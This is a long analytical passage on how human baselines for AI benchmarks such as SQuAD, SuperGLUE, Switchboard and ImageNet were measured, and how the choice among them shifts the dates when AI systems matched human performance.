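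In September 2026, Epoch rated SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". Its earlier review had called the error rate "relatively low", and the description under the new label still gives an estimate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

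If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the best model would already have solved about 97% of the sound tasks. But a model might pass a faulty test by luck or by reproducing the original fix from its training data, so the real limit is less definite.

The rating does not change any scores, but it makes some crossing dates less reliable than others. An expert level of about 80%, like the one implied by Stanford HAI's scaled chart, is so close to the limit that a few faulty tests could determine when AI crossed it. The date for a 30% level is more reliable because models still had many sound tasks left to solve when they crossed it.

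Epoch keeps the old FrontierMath page online, with a dated list of changes and version numbers, and does the same for its SWE-bench Verified setup. Anyone citing a crossing date can therefore give the version along with the model and score, so later readers can tell which corrections were made after that score.

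## Where the human scores came from

Database maintainers rarely measured the human scores themselves. Epoch AI, which held a contest to measure human performance on FrontierMath, is one of the few exceptions. Most maintainers copied a number from the paper that introduced a benchmark, or from its leaderboard, and left out who took the test and under what conditions. The table gives these details for the benchmarks that appear most often. It does not include ImageNet, whose best-known human score came from one person.

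| Benchmark | Human score | Who took the test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 2016 paper | 77.0% exact match, 86.8% F1 | Crowd workers, one answer per question | About 24 seconds a question |
| SQuAD 1.1, leaderboard | 82.3% exact match, 91.2% F1 | Crowd workers, one answer per question | About 24 seconds a question |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 overall | Mostly crowd workers, usually five per question | Often a sample of 100 questions per task |
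| VQA, first version | About 83% | Crowd workers | Score depends on agreement with other people's answers |
| MMLU | About 90% | Nobody | Estimate based on results in real exams |
| MATH | About 40% and 90% | One doctoral student and one olympiad medallist | Sample of 20 problems |
| GPQA Diamond | About 70% or 81% | Two different groups of subject experts | Multiple choice |
| OSWorld | About 72% | Computer science students | New to the tasks |
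| Atari | Different for each game | One professional games tester | About two hours' practice per game |
| Switchboard, Microsoft | 5.9% word errors | Professional transcribers, two per recording | Did not know it was a test |
| Switchboard, IBM | 5.1% word errors | Best of three professionals, plus a checker | Knew it was a test |

On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, a lower score is better.

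### SQuAD: one hurried answer per question

Each SQuAD question is about a Wikipedia paragraph, and the answer is a stretch of words from that paragraph. The questions are not multiple-choice, although *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes them that way.

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers $9 an hour and suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes. They collected at least three answers to every question in the development and test sets. To get a human score, they scored the second answer against the others.

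They scored answers in two ways. Exact match gives a point only if the answer is the same as one in the key, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the answer that are also in the key, and recall is the share of words in the key that are also in the answer. In one example, one person chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". With the longer version as the key, the shorter one has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%, but gets no credit for exact match.

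Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human "errors" were like this one, and that people rarely disagreed about the answer itself. A score of 77.0% therefore doesn't mean that people misunderstood 23% of the paragraphs. A program can gain points by learning how much text the crowd workers usually highlighted.

The method also puts people at a small disadvantage, because the score uses the best match with any answer in the key. A program's answer is compared with at least three answers, and the human answer with at least two. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the method probably underestimates human performance.

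There are at least four published human F1 scores for SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 86.8% on the test set and 90.5% on the development set. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, cites the 90.5% and adds a measurement of 80.7% by a different method. Databases usually repeat the leaderboard figure of 91.2%, which *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives as the known human performance. The 2016 results used version 1.0 of the dataset and the leaderboard uses version 1.1, which may explain part of the difference.

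The AI Index of 2021 uses the leaderboard's human score of 91.22%. It reports that the best system rose from 67.75% in August 2016 to above that score in September 2018. At that average pace, AI would have passed the paper's human score of 86.8% about five months earlier. But progress was faster at the start, and *NewsQA* reports a record of 77.8% by November 2016. At the average pace after that date, AI would have passed the paper's score about seven months before September 2018, in early 2018.

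Unlike the first SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 used the most common of several answers to each question (4.8 on average) as the human prediction. A group's vote is usually more accurate than one person's answer, so this baseline is higher than one person would typically score. The AI Index reports that systems took 25 months to pass the human baseline on the first SQuAD and 10 months on SQuAD 2.0, but the two baselines represent different levels of human performance.

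### SuperGLUE: ten tasks and several ways of scoring people

SuperGLUE's single human score combines results from several groups of people. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark from existing datasets. Declerck and colleagues explain that four of the ten tasks already had human scores from earlier papers, and that Wang's team measured the other six.

| Task | Questions people answered | How their answers were combined | Human score |
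|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 300 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 |
| MultiRC: reading several sentences | 166 | Majority vote of four people | 81.8 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 | Majority vote of five people | 93.6 |
| Six tasks tested by SuperGLUE's creators | 100 each | Majority vote of five people | 76.6 to 100 |

The remaining task, ReCoRD, is a reading test for which researchers hired 2,257 crowd workers. Its human score is 91.7.

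Voting can raise a score a lot. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. People often make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller, but the human score on WiC would probably have been well above 80 if its designers had used a vote. The five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list all scored between 77 and 78 on WiC, so they were close to an average individual and probably much further behind a group.

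Small samples add random error. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% on a sample of 100 questions, 3% of the test set. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The best of the five systems scored 92.4%, so its lead over people could be due to chance.

Averaging the tasks reduces this error, but by a rough calculation the overall human score still has a margin of error of more than one point. T5 scored 88.9 in 2019, less than a point below the human score, which systems passed only later. A different sample of questions could therefore have put the human score below T5's and made the crossing date earlier, possibly by a year or more.

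Workers also earned different rates, with $23.75 an hour on the six new tasks and $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the gap between people and systems on ReCoRD. They found no pay rate for MultiRC, on which people got 18.2% wrong even though each question has only two possible answers.

Some of the answer keys also contain errors. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is an effective substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key gives "true". A careful reader would answer "false" and be marked wrong. A program trained on thousands of examples might still give the keyed answer if it has picked up patterns in how the questions and labels go together.

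These baselines came from screened crowd workers, who were neither beginners nor experts. For the six new tasks, SuperGLUE trained workers on 30 examples and kept only those who scored at or above the median. For RTE, workers had to reach 65% accuracy on 20 practice examples. To use these scores as the top of the human range, a researcher would first have to argue that experts would do no better.

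### Switchboard: two measurements of the same calls

Switchboard has the best-documented disagreement between human baselines. The calls are conversations between strangers on an assigned topic, and the test set dates from a 2000 evaluation by NIST, the United States standards agency. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

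For years speech recognition researchers used a human error rate of 4%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) used about 4% as the human level when IBM's own system had an error rate of 8.0%. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) traces the figure to a 1997 paper by Lippmann. At Microsoft, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues found in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that Lippmann credited the figure to a "personal communication" and gave no data.

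To measure human performance, Xiong and colleagues used a commercial transcription company to which Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings a week. One week they added the test calls without comment. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) thought the resulting error rate of 5.9% was high and ran a more thorough test for IBM, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) later compared the two methods in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*.

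| | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers | The company's usual staff | Three people with good past results |
| Knew about the test | No | Yes |
| Checking | A second person corrected the first | A fourth person checked each of three transcripts |
| Context | Short, separate clips | The whole conversation |
| Score reported | The finished transcript | The best of the three |
| Error rate on Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.1% |
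| Error rate on CallHome | 11.3% | 6.8% |

CallHome is a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that access to the whole conversation helped IBM's transcribers there, because they could get used to unfamiliar names and ways of speaking.

Microsoft measured normal commercial work, and IBM measured what good transcribers can do with more time, so neither figure is a mistake. Even IBM's result isn't the limit of human accuracy. Stolcke and Droppo point out that more transcribers could take part, or could discuss their disagreements, so someone has to decide "where to draw the line on human effort". An earlier study of similar calls found that transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly.

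IBM used the best of three transcribers as its human baseline. After checking, their error rates were 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2%. IBM chose the best by their scores on the test itself, so the baseline is probably slightly better than the same person would achieve on new calls. Microsoft's method also favoured people a little, because the team used trial and error to remove formatting differences between the human transcripts and the reference.

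The crossing date depends on which of these figures a researcher chooses. The dates below are those on which the papers first appeared.

| Human error rate | Where it came from | First machine result at or below it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | Microsoft's transcription company | 5.8%, Microsoft | October 2016 |
| 5.6% | IBM's least accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.5%, IBM | March 2017 |
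| 5.1% | IBM's most accurate transcriber, after checking | 5.1%, Microsoft | August 2017 |
| 4% | The figure Lippmann gave | None by June 2022 | After June 2022 |

*The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a word error rate of 6.2% in September 2016, and Microsoft's system crossed the first baseline a month later. The 5.8% comes from a revised version of the human-parity paper dated February 2017, so a database that used the revision date would put the crossing in February 2017 instead of October 2016.

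*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported a result in August 2017 that only equals IBM's human score. A researcher who requires AI to beat people would instead use the 5.0% that *The CAPIO 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Han, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2018) reported in January 2018. The choice between the Microsoft and IBM baselines therefore changes the date at which AI reached the human level by 10 months if equalling people is enough, or 15 months if AI must beat them.

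Another objection to the claim of human parity, raised by Saon and colleagues, is that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, which could help a machine but not a person. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by scoring the familiar and new speakers separately. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers showed a similar gap, with 6.0% and 7.7%. The four new speakers were therefore probably harder to understand, although four people are too few to rule out some advantage for the machine.

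The reference transcripts have mistakes too. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compares two sets of transcripts of Switchboard calls and attributes some of the differences to the transcribers' guidelines. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct the test set's reference transcripts. When they rescored the output of an IBM research system, its error rate fell from the published 4.3% to 2.3%, partly because of the corrections and partly because they changed the scoring rules.

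Transcripts bought from commercial services had error rates from 4.33%, for a service that cost $2.75 a minute, to 12.95%, for a "first draft" at $0.79 a minute. The two least accurate transcripts did not separate the speakers, which made them harder to score. The human transcripts from 2016 and 2017 would probably also have lower error rates if they were scored against the corrected references. Until someone does that, nobody can compare the 2.3% fairly with the old baselines of 5.9% and 5.1%.

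The error rates of 5.1% to 5.9% came from these calls, but *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* notes that the public sometimes mistook them for a general human error rate. *The timing bottleneck* (2023) tested speech recognisers on natural conversation in six languages and found error rates far above 5%, about six years after machines had matched people on Switchboard.

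### Baselines from one person, or from nobody

MMLU's human score of about 90% is an estimate based on how strong candidates did in some of the real exams that its questions came from, with an average filling in for the rest. No expert took the whole test, and no one could be an expert in all of its subjects, so the baseline represents a hypothetical team with a specialist for each subject.

MATH is unusual because it has a low and a high human score on the same problems, which a traversal time requires. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Each attempted only 20 problems, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 19% to 64% for the student and 68% to 99% for the medallist. One student's score also doesn't show how well most students would do.

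The Atari baseline also depends on one person, a skilled games tester who was new to each game, whereas record holders may have practised for years. A researcher can use the tester's score as a lower benchmark and the record as a higher one, but the record may have been set on a different machine or in a longer game than the program was allowed.

OSWorld had more test-takers, but they were computer science students who did not know the software beforehand. Their score of about 72% is therefore a poor guide to how well someone who uses those programs at work every day would do.

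GPQA Diamond has two expert scores. OpenAI recruited its own experts, who got about 70%. Stanford HAI uses 81.2%, which is close to the figure from the benchmark's designers. The higher score is probably too high, because the designers chose the Diamond questions mostly from those their experts had answered correctly. They also required most non-experts to have failed, which lowers the non-expert score. Both criteria make the gap between experts and non-experts look wider than it would be on a fresh set of equally difficult questions.

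AI models passed the two expert baselines, 70% and 81.2%, only a few months apart. OpenAI's o1-preview passed the lower one in September 2024, when the company reported a score of about 78%. Its o3 passed the higher one in December 2024 or April 2025, depending on which of that model's two dates is used.

### What careful baselines look like

Wei, Paskov and colleagues studied human baselines across the field in *Position*, a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper with authors from RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that developers often claim "super-human" performance based on human tests that are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the claim.

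They reviewed research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. They found shortcomings in the existing methods, and they offer the checklist to researchers planning a new baseline.

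The older benchmarks have faults at all three stages. SuperGLUE's samples of 100 questions are a design problem. Low pay is an execution problem because it can make people careless. The missing pay rate for MultiRC is a reporting problem. A researcher who uses an old baseline can sometimes correct for bad design, for example by adding a margin of error, but can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

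*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to put the details of a human baseline in the report on the model itself, even if another organisation collected the baseline or has already described it elsewhere. Readers would then not have to trace a number through several papers, as Xiong and colleagues had to with the 4% for Switchboard.

HCAST is a good example of a baseline that researchers collected with care. It is a set of 189 tasks in areas such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it has 563 human attempts, or about three per task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which uses part of the data for METR's time horizons, describes the procedure:

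1. METR chose professionals with relevant experience.
2. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents.
3. The software recorded their screens and audio so that staff could check for cheating.
4. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than the others.
5. The researchers removed failed attempts and those with problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

The researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

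The method solves several of the problems with SuperGLUE and SQuAD. People and machines did the same tasks with the same tools, and the bonuses gave people a reason to try hard. But for tasks that nobody completed, the researchers estimated a time by hand. Removing failed attempts can also make a task look quicker than it is, because people who would have needed much longer may have given up.

A more basic problem for calculating a traversal time is that all of HCAST's participants were professionals. Its data show how long skilled people need for a task, but not how beginners would do. Measuring the lower level would require recruiting beginners to attempt the same tasks.

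### When a rough baseline is good enough

Careful human baselines take a lot of work. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and the checker spent up to two more. Three transcripts of the 2.1 hours of Switchboard calls therefore took roughly 85 to 100 hours. The six new SuperGLUE baselines needed 3,000 answers, which at one minute each would take 50 hours and cost about $1,200 in wages.

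A rough baseline can be enough to answer a simple question. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) tested whether GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, still left room for AI to improve. They gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples per task, and called the resulting score of 87.1 a conservative estimate. The best AI system scored 83.9 at the time, up from 70.0 when the benchmark launched a year earlier. Better-trained people might have scored higher, but at that pace AI would have needed only about three more months to pass a baseline 3 points higher.

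That is the main argument for rough baselines: when AI improves quickly, an error in the human score hardly moves the date. The argument holds for some of the rival baselines and fails badly for others:

| Benchmark | Rival human scores | Difference | Time between crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70% and 81% | 11 points | About 3 months |
| SQuAD, F1 | 86.8% and 91.2% | 4.4 points | About 5 to 7 months |
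| Switchboard | 5.9% and 5.1% errors | 0.8 points | 10 months |
| CallHome | 11.3% and 6.8% errors | 4.5 points | More than 15 months |
| Switchboard | 5.1% and 4% errors | 1.1 points | More than 4 years and 10 months |

The human scores disagree most on GPQA Diamond, but the disagreement there has the smallest effect on the date AI passed them, because AI improved fastest on that test. On Switchboard, the record error rate fell from 8.0% in May 2015 to 5.8% in October 2016, or about 1.6 points a year. It fell another 0.7 points in the next 10 months, then only 0.8 more by June 2022. An error of one point in the human score would have moved the date AI passed it by less than eight months at the 2015–2016 rate, but by about six years at the 2017–2022 rate.

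Part of the slowdown may come from mistakes in the test's reference transcripts. If the corrected transcripts are right, the machine was correct in many of the remaining cases scored as errors.

Traversal times have a further difficulty, because they depend on two baselines. If the true beginner and expert scores are higher than the recorded ones by d(beginner) and d(expert) points, and AI improves by g points a year near each level, then

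change in T ≈ d(expert) ÷ g(expert) − d(beginner) ÷ g(beginner)

Suppose both scores are 3 points too low, and AI improves by 30 points a year near the beginner level but by only 3 points a year near the expert level. Correcting the scores moves the beginner crossing about five weeks later and the expert crossing a year later, so T, the time between the two crossings, grows by almost 11 months. Using the same method for both groups doesn't cancel the error unless AI also improves at the same rate near both levels.

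Even at the beginner level, a small error in the human baseline can move the crossing date by years. The best systems had a 19.3% error rate on Switchboard in 2000, and Xiong and colleagues describe a plateau at around 15% in the mid-2000s that ended when researchers adopted deep neural networks. If untrained people made 16% errors, the beginner crossing would fall in the 2000s, but if they made 13%, it would fall several years later, after the plateau. A plateau can come at any level of skill, so a researcher has to check how fast the record was improving around a rough baseline before relying on it.

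## ImageNet: one crossing dated from several records

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a good dataset for trying the traversal-time formula on real numbers. People with and without training have taken the same test, so it has both a low and a high human level. Several databases also record AI scores on ImageNet, and their records differ, so the crossing dates depend on which database is used as well as which people set the baseline.

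From 2010, ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one official label. The organisers scored the systems on 100,000 test photographs whose labels they kept secret. Researchers could test their own systems on the validation set, another 50,000 photographs with public labels. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses matched the official label.

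### The human levels

The 5.1% figure used in most comparisons comes from Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They found that untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know the right category existed. They therefore relied on two annotators, A1 and A2, who practised first. Both had a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs of each, and picked five categories for each photograph they labelled.

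AI Impacts measured its beginner level with an online version of the same tool, which Andrej Karpathy, one of Russakovsky's co-authors, had published with photographs from the validation set. The five untrained people it tested got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%.

| Person | Practice | Test photographs | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500 photographs | 1,500 | 5.1% |
| A2 | 100 photographs | 258 | 12.0% |
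| Best of AI Impacts' five | None | Not given | 11% |
| Median of the five | None | Not given | 19% |
| Worst of the five | None | Not given | 26% |

The annotators averaged about one photograph a minute, so A1 practised for roughly eight hours and A2 for less than two. An "expert" on ImageNet is therefore someone with about a working day's practice, and A1 still had trouble with animals. Of A1's errors, 37% were confusions between similar kinds, such as breeds of dog, and 24% came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. Almost half of A2's errors came from overlooking the right category.

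The best untrained person did slightly better than A2, who had trained. That may be chance, because A2's 12.0% comes from a sample of 258 photographs and has a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points. The untrained people also had no time limit, so the most patient could keep looking for a better guess. Either way, A2's score is a poor choice for the top of the human range.

Two people together do much better than one. On 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but five, an error of 2.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues call this an "optimistic" human. The measure favours people, since two annotators have up to ten guesses between them. The photographs were also easier than average, judging by GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, which had an error of 4.9% on them and 6.7% on the full test set.

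### The records of AI scores

Eckersley and Nasser's table has nine rows for ImageNet, mostly contest results. The last column below lists scores from other sources that are missing from their table or differ from it.

| Date | EFF notebook | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 28.19%, NEC | – |
| October 2011 | 25.77%, XRCE | – |
| October 2012 | 16.42%, AlexNet | 15.3%, AlexNet with extra training photographs |
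| November 2013 | 11.74%, Clarifai | 11.20%, Clarifai with extra training photographs |
| August 2014 | 7.4%, VGG | 6.66%, GoogLeNet |
| January 2015 | – | 5.98%, Baidu |
| February 2015 | – | 4.94%, Microsoft; 4.8%, Google |
| April 2015 | 4.58%, "withdrawn" | – |
| December 2015 | 3.57%, Microsoft | 4.49%, a single Microsoft network on the validation set |
| September 2016 | 2.99%, Trimps-Soushen | – |
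| July 2017 | 2.25%, WMW | – |

The 2014 row wrongly lists VGG as the winner, with 7.4%. GoogLeNet won the photograph classification task with 6.66%, and VGG's result there was 7.32%. VGG did win the separate task of locating objects within photographs, so the 7.4% may come from its entry there. The mistake would change a crossing date only for a human level between 6.66% and 7.4%, and none of the scores above falls in that range.

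The "withdrawn" row of April 2015 is more serious because 4.58% is the first score in the notebook below A1's 5.1%. The score belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, which described its system in *Deep Image* (2015). The contest allowed each team two submissions a week to the server that scored the secret test photographs. ImageNet's organisers wrote in a letter of June 2015 that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The rules allowed about 47 submissions in that period.

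The limit exists because a team learns from each submission how well one version of its system does on the secret photographs, and can keep the version that happens to do best on them. The organisers said that Baidu's results might not be directly comparable with other teams'. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu apologised, and an update to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu’s Artificial-Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015) reported that Baidu changed its paper to admit the violation.

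A person reading the notebook can see that the row is marked "withdrawn" and ignore it, but a program that searches for the first score below 5.1% will stop at that row and report 10 April 2015.

The notebook also leaves out the result that made the claim of surpassing people famous. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, using six neural networks combined. The contest's own server scored the result. Their employer, Microsoft, announced that the system had "for the first time eclipsed the abilities of people" at this task. The notebook also omits a 4.8% result from Google that followed within days, which The Register lists. Without Baidu's row, the notebook has nothing between August 2014 and December 2015, so the crossing of A1's level appears about ten months late.

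Microsoft's system beat A1 by only 0.16 points, while A1's score, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. If A1's error on the whole test set would have been 4.0%, AI did not pass it until December 2015. If it would have been 6.2%, AI passed it in February 2015, or in January if one accepts Baidu's earlier result.

Kaiming He and colleagues described their result more cautiously than their employer did in its announcement. They wrote that it did not show that machines generally see better than people, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects. Their system made no errors in 113 categories, but missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights.

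### Three years, from four records

AI Impacts dates the beginner crossing to 2012 and the expert crossing to 2015, so it reports that AI took three years to go from untrained to trained human level. Its scores for both years differ from the notebook's. For 2012 it uses 15.3%, the error of a version of AlexNet trained on extra photographs, although its own page on AlexNet, *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, uses the 16.4% of the version trained without them. For 2015 it uses 4.49%, a single network's error on the validation set, whereas the notebook uses 3.57%, the error of several networks combined on the test set.

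These differences don't change the answer. Both AlexNet error rates are well below the untrained median of 19%, and the best result of the year before was well above it. Both Microsoft error rates are below 5.1% and appeared on 10 December 2015, 38 months after the contest results of 13 October 2012. That rounds to AI Impacts' three years.

Using the earlier Microsoft paper changes the interval to 28 months, from October 2012 to February 2015. The two papers are easy to confuse because Kaiming He is the first author of both, so "He et al. (2015)" can mean either. AI Impacts cites the December paper and doesn't mention the one from February.

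December is still the right date if the question is about single networks. In February, He and colleagues' best single network had a validation error of 5.71%, worse than A1's. Their single networks passed A1 only with the design they published in December. A researcher who wants to know when one network matched a person can defend 38 months, while one who accepts any system should use 28.

The same choice affects a leaderboard on Papers with Code. A volunteer could enter either 5.71% or 4.94% from the February paper, and only the second would put AI ahead of A1. AI Impacts used the site only to check that scores had kept improving up to 2020, so its three years don't depend on the leaderboard.

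The AI Index's yearly values also give three years if the crossings fall in 2012 and 2015, though the actual gap could be anywhere from 25 to 47 months. The Index's 2019 list of milestones puts ImageNet under 2016, which would make the gap four years. On the Index's 2026 chart, the untrained median is about 85% of the human baseline and AlexNet is about 88%. If the chart's ImageNet line starts in 2012, it starts above the untrained median, so the chart doesn't show that crossing.

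AI Impacts also reports that AI needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level. That count starts with LeNet, a 1998 network that predates the ImageNet test by more than a decade, so it reflects the age of the research field. The three-year figure is based only on ImageNet scores.

### Other people, other traversal times

The next table applies the formula to pairs of scores other than the median beginner and the better annotator. The times are in months and are the author's calculations, not results that AI Impacts published. The three columns for A1 use Microsoft's February 2015 result, the existing notebook with Baidu's row, and the notebook without that row.

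| Beginner level and crossing | A2, November 2013 | A1, February 2015 | A1, April 2015 | A1, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five, October 2011 | 25 | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Median of five, October 2012 | 13 | 28 | 30 | 38 |
| Best of five, August 2014 | −9 | 6 | 8 | 16 |

The number is negative because AI passed A2, the "expert", whose error was 12.0%, nine months before it passed the best untrained person, the "beginner", whose error was 11%. The formula gives meaningless results when the expert is worse than the beginner.

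With A1 as the expert, the time from beginner to expert level runs from 6 to 50 months. Changing the beginner moves it by 34 months, and changing the AI record moves it by 10. AI Impacts gives only the lowest, middle and highest of its five scores, but the other two can be bounded. The second-worst person almost certainly has the same crossing date as the median, October 2012, because no record fell between 25.8% and 16.4%. The second-best person's crossing date could be October 2012, November 2013 or August 2014, which would put A1's level, reached in February 2015, 28, 15 or 6 months later, respectively.

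Rounding can move some of these dates. The worst person's 74% could be anything from 73.5% to 74.5%, and the 2011 winner scored 74.2%. If the person got 74.4% right, AI passed that level a year later, with AlexNet. The best person's 89% could likewise be 88.7%, which the version of Clarifai with extra photographs had already passed in November 2013.

Another weakness of the 2011 crossing is that the people took a later version of the test than the 2011 winner. The organisers changed the list of categories between 2010 and 2011 and again between 2011 and 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the number of categories and photographs stayed about the same, but comparing the people with the 2011 winner assumes that the two lists were equally hard to within a fraction of a point.

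The median beginner and A1 are the best-supported pair, because both crossings came after the last change to the categories and AI passed the beginner level by a wide margin. Two to three years is a fair estimate of the time between the two crossings. That interval covers the step from no practice to about eight hours of it, so it is weak evidence of how long AI took to reach the level of people who know animals or plants professionally.

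### What new labels do to the 2015 claim

All these dates depend on the official labels and the five-guess rule, and both have faults. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, each with its own category, but only one is the official answer. Allowing five guesses makes up for some of this, but it also makes hard distinctions easier. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain to include the right one.

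Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, replaced both rules with multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per photograph and accepts any right answer. They collected every first guess that 72 models had made on 40,683 photographs, a total of 182,597 different answers, and three of the researchers marked each answer as right or wrong. About 18% of the validation photographs had more than one right answer. For the typical model, top-5 accuracy was 7.4 points higher than multi-label accuracy.

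*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found the same weakness in photographs with several objects. Models' top-5 scores on these photographs were far higher than their scores on stricter measures, so top-5 scores may overstate how good the models are.

Five members of Shankar's team then took the test, after preparing much more than A1 had. They practised on photographs from a set of 3,000, wrote a guide to 431 categories and had 100 example photographs per category instead of 13. Each labelled 1,000 photographs from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers built by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

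| Test-taker | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Best model (FixRes) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Second model (AdvProp) | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |

Shankar and colleagues estimate that their five people were 3 to 9 points better than the AI of early 2015. That puts the systems behind the first claims at about 88% or 89%, below all five people. On the original photographs, AI passed Person A between early 2015 and AdvProp's publication in 2019, but had not passed Person E by 2020. On ImageNetV2, the best model scored below all five people.

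This doesn't make Microsoft's 2015 claim false, because it compared the model's top-5 error with one annotator's, and the model's recorded error was lower. The new test changed the answer key, the number of guesses and the people's training all at once. Better training probably explains part of the difference, because a better-trained A1 would also have had an error below 5.1% on the old test. The delay can't be divided among these changes without the five people's top-5 scores.

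The new comparison may also favour people slightly. The labellers were authors of the paper, and the answer key reflects the team's own view of the boundaries between categories. Three of them had seen the test photographs while building the key, although they stayed away from them for six months. The other two, Persons D and E, had not seen them, and both beat the best model. After the test, the team checked the human answers too, without letting people see which were their own, and added labels to 531 of the 2,000 photographs. Without those labels, people would have lost points for correct answers that no model had given.

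People and models also failed on different photographs. All five people missed ten of them, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed 27, of which 19 showed objects. On the 590 object categories, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, compared with 95% and 89% for the best model. AI would therefore have passed people later on a test with fewer dog breeds.

Other teams have relabelled the same photographs. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had five raters judge each proposed label for the validation set. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and the team dropped the other 3,163 (6.3%), which had no labels left. Recent models' gains were much smaller on the new labels than on the old ones.

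The 2017 winner's error was 2.25%, well below that 6.3%. If the test set resembles the validation set, the winner matched the official label on at least about 64% of the photographs for which the raters accepted no label. Some of those labels may have been right, since the raters' procedure can miss correct ones. But part of the improvement after 2015 probably came from learning how ImageNet's labels were assigned, which people could hardly do with a few hours' practice.

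A crossing date on the new labels also depends on which version of them is used. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, revised Shankar's labels and merged overlapping categories, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) tests models on the revised set. As with Switchboard's corrected transcripts, someone would have to rescore the human answers before comparing them with a newer model's.

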